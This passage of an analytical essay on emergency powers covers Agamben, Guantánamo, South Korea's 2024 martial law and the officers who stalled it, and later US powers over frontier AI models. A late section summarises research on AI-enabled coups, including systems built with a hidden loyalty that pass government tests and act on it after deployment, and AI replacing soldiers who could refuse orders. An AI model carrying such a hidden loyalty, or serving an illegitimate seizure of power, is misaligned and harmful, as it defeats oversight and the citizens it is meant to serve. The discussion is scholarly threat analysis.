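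The description fits ordinary decrees much less well, though Agamben treats them as part of the same development. In Italy, for example, the cabinet can issue a decree with the force of law, but the decree lapses unless parliament approves it within sixty days. Its force comes from the constitution and depends on parliament. Italian governments evaded the limit for years by reissuing lapsed decrees, until the Constitutional Court banned the practice in 1996.

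### The Roman standstill

Agamben prefers to begin with the Roman *iustitium*, a standstill of the law, rather than the dictatorship, where writers on emergency power usually start. When the Senate learned of a grave threat, it could call on the consuls to take whatever measures would save the state. It could also declare a *tumultus*, a state of disorder, which led to a iustitium. Roman grammarians compared the word to "solstice" because the law stood still, as the sun does at the solstice. Cicero urged the Senate to proclaim a iustitium against Mark Antony.

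Unlike a dictatorship, a iustitium created no new office. It freed the existing magistrates from legal restraints, above all the ban on killing a citizen without a judgement by the people. Agamben thinks modern emergencies work the same way, which is why he denies that Hitler and Mussolini were dictators in the technical sense. Hitler was a legally appointed chancellor who left the old constitution in place and built a second structure beside it.

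This is a useful correction to Rossiter's yardstick, because a modern president usually holds office already when the emergency begins.

Agamben's picture of a complete legal void is less convincing. He asks whether a magistrate who killed a citizen during a iustitium could later stand trial for it, and answers that such a magistrate neither applies the law nor breaks it, but "un-executes" it. But the Romans did hold trials over such killings. Lucius Opimius, the consul whose men killed the reformer Gaius Gracchus and his followers in 121 BC under a Senate emergency decree, was tried the next year and acquitted. Cicero went into exile in 58 BC because he had executed conspirators without trial.

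The legal theorist Leila Brännström, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Use the Legal Argument* (2008), reads Agamben as accepting that people can settle the legal character of acts committed during an exception once it is over. Gross's model of extra-legal measures depends on that later judgement. Agamben's real challenge to Gross is that in a permanent exception the time for that judgement never comes.

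### Benjamin against Schmitt

Agamben takes the idea of a permanent exception from the German Jewish critic Walter Benjamin. In "Critique of Violence" (1921), Benjamin distinguished violence that makes law, as in a revolution that founds a state, from violence that preserves law, as in policing. He thought each kept leading to the other, and he looked for a "pure" violence that would break the cycle.

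Schmitt published *Political Theology* the following year. Agamben reads it as a reply to Benjamin because Schmitt's sovereign suspends the constitution but still belongs to the legal order, so no violence is wholly outside the law. Agamben infers this connection, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

In 1940 Benjamin wrote that the "state of exception" in which the oppressed live is the rule. Agamben uses this against Schmitt as follows:

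1. Schmitt justifies suspending the law by its purpose, which is to restore the normal conditions in which law can apply.
2. This makes sense only if the exception and normal life occur at different times or in different places.
3. If the exception is permanent, the suspension restores nothing.
4. The claim that it serves the law is then a fiction, and only force remains.

The argument works against Schmitt if the exception really is permanent. But Agamben also says there is no way back to the rule of law, because legal rights ultimately rest on the power to suspend them. He thinks politics must instead cut the link between violence and law. His claim that there is no way back follows only if the power to suspend is essential to law as such, and Brännström complains that Agamben never clearly explains what he means by "law". The history does not establish the claim, since a practice that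 became routine under some governments could become rare again under others.

*Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* also argues that if the exception removes every standard, Agamben has no reason to prefer Benjamin's revolution to Schmitt's authoritarian state. He could answer that Benjamin wanted to strengthen the struggle against fascism. That is a good reason, but it relies on a standard that the exception has not removed.

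### Bare life and Guantánamo

Agamben calls a human life stripped of legal and political standing "bare life". His model is the *homo sacer* of archaic Roman law, a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder but nobody could sacrifice to the gods. International Socialism notes that no significant record survives of how the Romans applied this status, so the figure serves better as an illustration than as historical evidence.

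Agamben's main modern example is the detention of terrorist suspects after September 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act let the attorney general detain foreign suspects but required the government to charge or expel them within seven days. But George W. Bush's military order of 13 November 2001 let the government hold foreigners indefinitely and try them before military commissions. The Taliban fighters held by American forces at Guantánamo Bay were neither prisoners of war nor people accused of a crime. Agamben wrote that the order produced a "legally unnamable and unclassifiable being", and in an interview he compared the detainees' legal situation to that of Jews in the Nazi camps.

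Brännström replies that a great deal of law applied at Guantánamo. Officials classified the prisoners as "unlawful combatants", wrote memos to justify the label and set up several review procedures. She argues that the law included these men on terrible terms, much as colonial law had included its subjects. This account fits the facts better than Agamben's idea of a legal void. It also matters in practice, because a lawyer can challenge a classification in court.

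Lawyers did so repeatedly. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Supreme Court let the detainees contest their imprisonment in federal court. Congress took most of that right away in 2005. After the Court ruled against the military commissions in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), Congress authorised new ones and tried to remove pending cases from the courts. Humphreys thought the victory in *Rasul* had ultimately enlarged the area outside judicial control. But in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), decided after he and Brännström had written, the Court restored the detainees' right by five votes to four. Even so, fifteen of the roughly 780 men held at the prison were still there in January 2025. Agamben was wrong about the absence of law, but the detention was indefinite for some of the men.

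Agamben also treats Guantánamo as a model of everyone's condition. In his view, modern states manage biological life so closely that all citizens are in some sense *homines sacri*. Brännström objects that this puts coma patients, death row prisoners, Guantánamo detainees and people killed on motorways in roughly the same class. The best defence is that Agamben is describing how exposed people are, not how badly officials currently treat them. German Jews, for example, were full citizens before the state stripped them of their rights. But a legislator choosing between sixty days' detention with a judge and indefinite detention without one needs to know which is worse and why, and Agamben gives no way to compare them.

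### The pandemic dispute

The same difficulty appeared in February 2020, when the Italian government sealed off eleven northern towns to slow the spread of COVID-19. On 26 February Agamben published "The Invention of an Epidemic", translated in *Three Notes on the Virus* (2020), in which he called the emergency measures "frenetic, irrational and entirely unfounded". He quoted Italy's National Research Council, which had said 80 to 90 percent of cases caused only mild or moderate symptoms.

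François Rastier, in *Giorgio Agamben and the "Objective Conspiracy"* (2020), pointed out that the council had also said 4 percent of patients needed intensive care. That was enough to overwhelm hospitals when many people fell ill at the same time. By the end of March more than 12,000 people in Italy had died.

Agamben's friend Jean-Luc Nancy, a French philosopher, replied in an exchange with him (2020) that Agamben had once advised him not to have a heart transplant, and that he would probably have died soon if he had followed the advice. The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito was closer to Agamben on one point. In the Antipode Online interview *The Biopolitics of Immunity in Times of COVID-19* (2020), he warned that letting doctors make political decisions shrinks the scope for politics and can make social deviance look like a disease.

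A critic in boundary 2 found it ironic that Agamben, the philosopher of bare life, disputed estimates meant to save lives. Agamben argues that people who give up friendship, freedom and even funerals merely to survive have already accepted a reduction to bare life. His argument raises a serious question about what people should sacrifice for safety, but the answer depends on how great the danger is, which he misjudged.

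Agamben's defenders say he was writing about government, not medicine. Ill Will's *Marginal Notes* argues that he never firmly denied that the virus existed and only questioned how officials managed it. According to *The Italian Laboratory* (Stimilli, 2020), his main fear was that politicians would use the virus to make exceptional measures regular. This defence fits his later notes better than his first, which referred to an "alleged epidemic".

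On 17 March 2020 Agamben wrote that the state of exception "has truly become the normal condition" (quoted by van den Berge). Italy's government ended its state of emergency on 31 March 2022, but in *The Two Faces of Power* (2023) Agamben still held that people live under a state of exception. He may have meant something broader than the formal declaration, such as habits of surveillance and obedience that remain after it lapses. But if the end of an emergency is not evidence against the theory, it is hard to know what evidence would be.

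### Legislatures, courts and the missing proposal

Humphreys criticises Agamben for saying little about the separation of powers and nothing about how judges might matter. He points to the British ruling of December 2004 against the indefinite detention of foreign suspects. He also offers the best defence of Agamben, which is that the state still controlled these men's lives through the electronic tags and house arrest imposed by the control orders that replaced detention. But the men did leave prison, and Agamben's theory does little to account for that difference.

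In *Concepts and Dangers of Authoritarian Law and Politics* (2025), the political scientist Attila Antal reports a survey by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg of how about 106 countries responded to the Covid-19 pandemic up to mid-July 2020. It found that 52 percent relied on legislation. Of the countries with detailed emergency provisions in their constitutions, only 43 percent declared an emergency under them.

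The share of countries that passed laws cannot settle whether Agamben is right, though it seems to count against him. He holds that a state of exception does not need a formal declaration, and his French examples are mostly statutes in which parliament gave its power away. It would help more to know how many of the legislatures that passed laws kept control and took the powers back.

Antal himself finds Agamben useful, arguing that authoritarian populist governments increasingly practise the permanent exception Agamben described. They keep a crisis going, manage its effects instead of its causes, and present chosen groups as enemies. Hungary, one of Antal's main examples, declared an emergency over the pandemic in 2020 and another over the war in Ukraine in 2022.

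This version is easier to defend because it concerns only some governments, so evidence can count for or against it. But it gives up Agamben's claim that democracies generally share the condition. Antal also relies on the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who describes autocrats consolidating power through properly enacted laws, with no independent body to test them.

Agamben proposes no institutional remedy. *Lawless Sovereignty* criticizes him for implying that people should confront this kind of power without explaining how. He could consistently reply that any new safeguard would rest on the same power to suspend the law. *Stasis: Civil War, Revolution and Destitution in Giorgio Agamben's Homo Sacer Series* develops a more positive idea from his work, a "destituent power" that would make sovereign power inoperative without founding a new state.

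Brännström prefers legal argument, which she regards as a form of political action. Someone who insists in court that a detainee is a person with rights is already contesting the government's treatment of him. The Guantánamo litigation was slow and often unsuccessful, but it supports her view because it won the detainees hearings and, for some, orders for their release.

### Algorithmic states of exception

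The computing scholar Dan McQuillan applied Agamben's idea to automated decisions in *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015). He argues that systems that predict behaviour from data increasingly produce actions that have the force of law but lie outside legal control. People lose options because of a statistical pattern, often without evidence, reasons or an appeal. He calls the effect "continuous partial states of exception".

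His examples vary in severity. Travellers on the American no-fly list usually learned they were on it only when they tried to board a plane. Police in Chicago used an algorithm to draw up a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a commander visited them with warnings. Facebook's software could close an account with no real explanation and no one to appeal to.

McQuillan considers privacy and data protection law useful as a tactic but "futile as a strategy", for two reasons. Predictive systems hide how they reach a conclusion, so no one can openly weigh the evidence. And a state of exception, as Agamben defines it, removes the possibility of legal regulation. The first reason is a real obstacle, although a judge doesn't need to understand the statistics behind an unexplained score to reject it. The second holds only if these systems create an exception in Agamben's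 sense, which McQuillan assumes but needs to prove.

One of McQuillan's own sources, on a trial over the no-fly list, shows the difficulty. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian academic, sued the US government, and in 2014 the judge found that an FBI agent had put her on the list by filling in a form incorrectly. The judge ordered the government to correct its records. Ibrahim was listed because of a human mistake rather than a prediction, and a court was able to put it right. But she had to wait about nine years, which gives some support to McQuillan's view that such lists escape ordinary legal protection.

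McQuillan follows Agamben in turning to Benjamin for a form of resistance that neither makes law nor preserves it. He suggests the hackers of Anonymous, who attacked the websites and databases of organisations they considered complicit in surveillance, and "cryptoparties", where people teach one another to encrypt their messages. Encryption can make surveillance more expensive, but it does not help someone whose name is already on a list. In a later article, McQuillan proposes people's councils to contest the judgements of machine learning systems. Someone on a list could complain to such a council, but it could remove the name only if officials had to obey it.

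## Whether emergency orders need people to carry them out

Nearly all theories of emergency power depend on the people who receive the orders, though most concentrate on the person who gives them. A Roman dictator commanded citizen soldiers who would have lost their votes if he had seized power. Ackerman hopes that some prison officials will hand detainees over to the judges once an emergency has lapsed. Gross expects a police officer to hesitate before breaking the law because she may face prosecution. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or leak it, and a leader who cannot replace them in time may have to back down.

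On 3 December 2024, after months of conflict with an opposition-controlled National Assembly, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared South Korea's first martial law in more than forty years. It lasted about six hours. The constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members, 151 out of 300, ask him to.

### Six hours in Seoul

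Yoon made the announcement on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. According to a timeline in Newsday (2024), he said he was defending the country from North Korean communist forces and accused the opposition of sympathising with them.

At 10:46 the army asked for permission to fly helicopters through Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval it needed, could not get a clear answer about the flight's purpose and refused. He refused three times in all, delaying the helicopters by forty minutes, according to the legal scholar Won (2025) in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*.

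By 11 p.m. crowds were gathering outside the Assembly, where about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there, asked the public to come and help lawmakers get inside, and climbed over a fence. Shortly before 11:30 the military issued a decree that banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties and put the media under its control.

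The helicopters arrived at 11:40 carrying special forces soldiers. The Council on Foreign Relations counted at least 280 of them. By about midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached the Assembly, but many could not get into the chamber. Soldiers smashed a window to enter the main building, and lawmakers' aides piled furniture in the hallways to stop them.

Yoon telephoned commanders himself. Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee* reports that Gwak, the head of the Special Warfare Command, described one call to the Assembly's defence committee a week later. Yoon said the lawmakers did not seem to have a quorum yet and ordered him to break down the door and drag them out. Gwak asked his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity. They told him no, and he ordered the troops to go no further. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital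 Defense Command had a similar order to remove lawmakers. He told troops on their way not to cross Seogang Bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.

The speaker, who had also climbed a fence, opened the session at 12:35 a.m. At 1:02 the 190 lawmakers present voted unanimously to end martial law, and within minutes soldiers and police began to leave.

Yoon announced that he was complying only at about 4:20, and his cabinet formally lifted martial law at about 4:30. He may have considered other options before then. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports that a military official surnamed Oh testified that he had overheard a call from Yoon to the Capital Defense Command. According to Oh, Yoon said the troops should keep trying to get inside even if the vote passed, and that he could declare martial law two or three more times.

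### What the rule did and what the soldiers did

The constitutional rule helped because it was simple. Yoon had to lift martial law if 151 legislators voted to demand it, and he had no veto. An American president could have vetoed a similar resolution and kept the troops in place while Congress prepared to vote again. The vote also gave the soldiers a clear reason to stop, and they backed down when lawmakers told them about it.

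But the rule did not ensure that lawmakers could get into the chamber. The resolution passed with 39 votes more than it needed, so soldiers could have defeated it by keeping out forty of the lawmakers who voted for it. Without Colonel Kim's forty-minute delay, the helicopters would have landed at about 11 p.m., when lawmakers were only beginning to arrive. According to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Constitutional Court later said that the quick vote was "only possible due to public resistance and the passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police.

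Earlier South Korean emergencies support the court. Won (2025), in *Testing Democratic Resilience*, points out that in 1952 the president ignored an Assembly resolution to lift martial law. In May 1980 soldiers enforcing martial law in the city of Gwangju killed well over a hundred people. A constitution therefore cannot count on soldiers being reluctant. The American soldiers who removed Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast in 1942 also obeyed orders, and an unpopular minority can expect less help from reluctant soldiers than 190 members of parliament can.

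The events are also a problem for Schmitt's definition of the sovereign. Yoon decided that an exception existed and what to do about it, but what he decided on did not happen. A follower of Schmitt could say that Yoon was therefore not sovereign, and that the Assembly was, or perhaps the officers who held back. But the definition would then identify the sovereign only after the soldiers had chosen whom to obey, so it could not help a soldier make that choice.

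The effect of the law is also hard to separate from the officers' own reluctance, because several of them objected on legal grounds. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered his troops to seize the National Election Commission's servers, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues told him that this would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the army's 1st Corps, advised that the orders the corps had received were illegal. Won reports that her corps sent no troops, while others did.

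Some stories about that night are probably too flattering. In one, counterintelligence troops reached the election commission but delayed carrying out their orders until the Assembly had voted, for example by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) took this account from an opposition lawmaker, who credited the troops with keeping the servers safe. But the Constitutional Court found that other soldiers entered the commission's headquarters, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

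Others obeyed in some ways and resisted in others. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to seal off the Assembly but did not carry out an order to arrest lawmakers. Colonel Cho, who had stopped his troops at the bridge, now faces trial. A special prosecutor first treated his conduct as passive or as a refusal, but in August 2026 a second team charged him with taking part in the insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports the new team's allegation that he sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not withdraw them immediately when ordered to remove lawmakers. His lawyers say he thought the operation was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and kept the troops back on purpose.

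Whatever Colonel Cho intended, troops who had not crossed the river could not remove anyone. But if the court convicts him, the next colonel may conclude that obeying slowly is the most dangerous choice, because it may anger the president at the time and still look like participation to a prosecutor two years later.

### The trials

Yoon's first final conviction came in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence. The case concerned how he declared martial law and his later resistance to arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The more serious insurrection charge is still under appeal.

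| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removed Yoon from office unanimously |
| 18 December 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removed the police chief for blocking lawmakers |
| January 2026 | Seoul Central District Court | Sentenced Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, to 23 years for rebellion |
| 19 February 2026 | Seoul Central District Court | Sentenced Yoon to life for leading an insurrection |
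| 9 July 2026 | Supreme Court | Upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence |
| 4 December 2026 | Seoul High Court | Cut Yoon's sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23 |

In the drone case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. His lawyers said the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying trash. The Associated Press' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports that prosecutors are seeking the death penalty in the insurrection case. South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997. The High Court has set its ruling in the insurrection case for 26 January 2027.

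The courts disagreed about how to treat the failure of Yoon's plan. The Constitutional Court said the failure did not make his violations less serious. The court that sentenced him to life treated as mitigating that most of the plan had failed and that the troops had used almost no violence, as Financial News (2026) reports. That court therefore gave Yoon some credit for restraint that his own officers had shown against his orders.

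### What AI could replace

Yoon held the presidency, had issued a decree and could call his commanders directly, but he lacked people who would fully carry out his orders. AI systems might one day do part of that work for a leader in his position.

Alan Rozenshtein, a US law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that "the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". A president cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees in about four hundred agencies. Civil servants can delay an instruction, misread it or quietly resist it, and often they don't know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks this friction may help protect Americans from tyranny.

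Rozenshtein expects AI to remove the practical limits on a president's control of federal agencies in two steps. First, the government would monitor its employees. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign, and its Department of Government Efficiency sorted the replies with Meta's AI model Llama 2. Rozenshtein points out that similar software could search every email and memo for signs of dissent. Second, the government would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and check each agency's decisions against it. This would in effect apply the president's views to every decision, down to wetlands permits and food labels. In an emergency, the president could use his powers in every agency at once.

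Rozenshtein has a real example only for the first of the two steps, and the events in Seoul suggest that monitoring alone may not be enough. Yoon telephoned the police chief six times and knew that his troops had not reached the chamber. With better information, he would have known sooner which officers were stalling, but he still would have had to find others within two hours. Rozenshtein's contrast between practical and constitutional limits is also too sharp, since Colonel Yoon Bi-na delayed an order by citing the constitution.

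*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that replacing officials with AI would be a larger change than watching them. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

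They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves, which would pass the government's tests and act on that loyalty after the military had deployed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons. The first route is the most relevant to emergency powers, because a declared emergency gives a leader a reason to deploy such systems quickly and legal authority that looks valid.

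Some of the jobs that people refused to do in Seoul would be easy to automate. Software could approve any flight with the right military code without checking the flight's purpose. It could also copy an election commission's servers, or use phone records to locate the fourteen politicians and others whom the defence minister wanted the military to track down. Carrying 190 people out of a barricaded chamber would be much harder to automate, and no army has robots that could do it today. But one colonel at an airspace desk delayed the whole operation, so a leader could remove much of the obstruction by automating a few such posts, even if most of the army remained human.

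Automation would also weaken Gross's model, because the threat of prison cannot deter software. Only the people who gave the order would still risk prosecution, and they usually have the most power to avoid it.

### Errors, technicians and suppliers

There is good evidence that AI gives rulers less control than they hope for. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in systems that predict who is dangerous. If the government lowers the threshold for flagging people so that the system misses fewer real opponents, it also flags more innocent people and angers them.

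False alarms are a severe problem because real opponents are rare. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If officials check everyone it flags by hand, they lose the speed that made the system attractive. People also learn to avoid the signals the system looks for, and local officials and suppliers distort the data to make themselves look good.

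China's pandemic health codes gave each person a green, yellow or red status and confined many people without a clear explanation. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of some bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls contributed to nationwide demonstrations that November, and the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions in December. In Iran, AI cameras that detected women without headscarves did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and foreign militias.

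Their claim that better AI cannot solve the dilemma is probably too strong. At 99.999 percent accuracy, the same scan would flag only about ten innocent people, though no system is likely to predict dissent that well while people are trying to evade it. More importantly, their argument applies only to the search for unknown opponents. They accept that AI is good at identifying people a government already knows about, and the people Yoon wanted to find were well-known public figures. A leader who needs to control a capital for one night can also tolerate many errors that would cause trouble over several years.

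The Iranian case supports both sides. Cameras could not replace men willing to shoot, so the regime still depended on those men's obedience. But if machines had done the shooting, the cameras' errors would have provided little protection.

AI systems also need engineers to maintain the computers and update the software, and companies to supply the chips and models. Any of them can refuse, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI shows that a supplier may object to what a government wants. But there are far fewer of these people than soldiers, so a government has fewer to persuade or replace. Their refusal may also come too late, because an installed system can run for a night without them. Some suppliers cannot cut off access at all. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama, because anyone can download and run the model.

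### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems take over work from soldiers and officials, designers could try to make them able to refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) should refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders it. They call an agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman", and they are especially worried about governments using such agents.

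A law-following system might be more dependable than a human subordinate in some respects. It has no career or family to protect, and it can't be beaten into obeying. A commander allegedly beat a major who objected to the election commission order until the major got on the bus. But many copies of one system would tend to make the same decision, so a government that found a way around one copy's refusal could probably get around them all. In Seoul, by contrast, one corps stayed in its barracks while others sent troops, so no single mistake or threat determined what the whole army did.

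The proposal also depends on who defines "unlawful". Rozenshtein, who mentions law-following AI as a possible remedy, notes that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. This is harder in an emergency, when the law may be changing by the hour. If the executive's lawyers define the term, they can approve almost anything, as the Justice Department did with the CIA's interrogation methods in 2002. Judges are more independent but slower. The soldiers had to decide whether to obey on the night of Yoon's declaration, but the Constitutional Court took four months to rule it illegal.

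Some defects in an emergency order are easier to detect than others. Whether South Korea faced a real crisis was a matter of judgement, but a system could detect that the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned the proclamation. Yoon later falsified the official proclamation to hide his failure to consult the cabinet properly, so a system that relies on documents needs some protection against forged ones.

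A narrower approach would be to list in advance a few acts that no emergency can justify. South Korea's constitution lets martial law restrict the press, public gatherings, and the powers of the executive and the courts, but it does not mention the powers of the Assembly. An order to keep lawmakers out of the chamber was therefore unlawful even if the declaration was valid. A system with a fixed rule against obstructing the legislature could have refused the order without deciding whether the emergency was real. It could also stop work when the emergency's term expires or the legislature votes to end it. Checking these conditions means counting days or votes, much like the questions Ackerman leaves to judges.

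Fixed rules would not help when the law itself authorises the abuse. The Reichstag fire decree of 1933 had a basis in Article 48, and an AI system that strictly followed the law would probably have helped the police make arrests under it. A human soldier can appeal to something beyond the current law. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, whose superiors ordered him to drag out lawmakers in Seoul, testified that he owed obedience only when the mission was to defend the nation and its people. Designers could try to give an AI system a similar standard, but the company or ministry that wrote the standard would then have a say in which emergency orders the government could carry out.

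## Emergency powers over AI that exist or are proposed

Congress has not passed a law that lets officials shut down an AI system in an emergency. In June 2026, however, the American government used an export law to force two of the most capable AI models offline within hours. That month Donald Trump also set up a voluntary review of new models through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two older statutes, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, also give the president some power over AI companies. The main federal proposal for a power specific to AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

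| Power | Who declares and holds it | What it allows | How it ends | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Requiring a licence before foreigners can use a model | Commerce grants a licence or withdraws the letter | Courts, very narrowly |
| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers | Early government access, if the developer agrees | No end date | Nobody can enforce rights under it in court |
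| Defense Production Act | President | Putting government orders ahead of other customers | Most powers lapse unless Congress renews them | Courts and Congress |
| Emergency economic powers | President, after declaring a national emergency | Blocking dealings that involve a foreign interest | After a year, unless the president renews | Courts, mainly on what the statute allows |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | Secretary of homeland security | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown | No end date | The secretary, then a federal appeals court |

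### The order that took two models offline

In a letter received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the practical effect "a global kill switch".

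According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter relied on two legal grounds. A 2018 statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets it inform a company that particular exports need a licence. Commerce often sends such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, and the government does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

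It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. A model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, are fairly clearly a technology that the government can control. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet, and export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

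The two sides also disagreed about that. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. Outsiders had little basis for choosing between these accounts because the government at first disclosed neither the letter nor its reasons.

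In June, the Commerce Department decided that a danger existed, chose the remedy and kept the power to decide when it would end, without anyone declaring an emergency. The 2018 statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. Anthropic has since released a later version of Fable to the public.

### A voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*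 (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme like this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

After the letter to Anthropic, declining looked riskier. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had also begun to choose which organisations get early access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

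The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In October it was still unclear exactly which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

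An informal power like this is hard to end or review. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and because nobody declared the arrangement, it has no expiry date. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. It does not claim that this has happened. It accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that people outside the government have no way to check.

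### Older statutes and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government orders needed for national defence. In October 2023 Joe Biden used another part of the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests, a requirement that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress designed the Act to get goods produced, so it is better suited to making an AI company supply its products than to blocking them.

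In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened otherwise to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would discourage other military contractors from using its products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

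The Pentagon chose the label, which Rozenshtein calls "legally dubious". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work. When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June, Hegseth celebrated it and said the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic "forever". The Pentagon and Anthropic were still fighting over the label in federal court in August.

The dispute shows how little a supplier's refusal achieves when a competitor is ready to sign. It also made the June order harder to trust. Commerce may have had a sound security reason, but it acted against a company that another department was trying to punish, and the government reportedly was not planning similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

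The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the 2026 tariff ruling, applies to AI mainly through companies' foreign customers. In January 2021 Trump used it to order rules requiring cloud computing companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. A president could probably use it to stop an American company from serving a hostile government. The act gives a president much less power over an American company's service to Americans, because the transaction has to involve a foreign interest. It also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and it is unclear whether an AI model's answers count.

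*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity to stop an AI system.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a more ordinary kind of power, which is to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It doesn't have to declare an emergency to use either power. Both belong to a permanent system of regulation with published duties, so a company can at least see which rules it may have broken.

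### The AI Kill Switch Act

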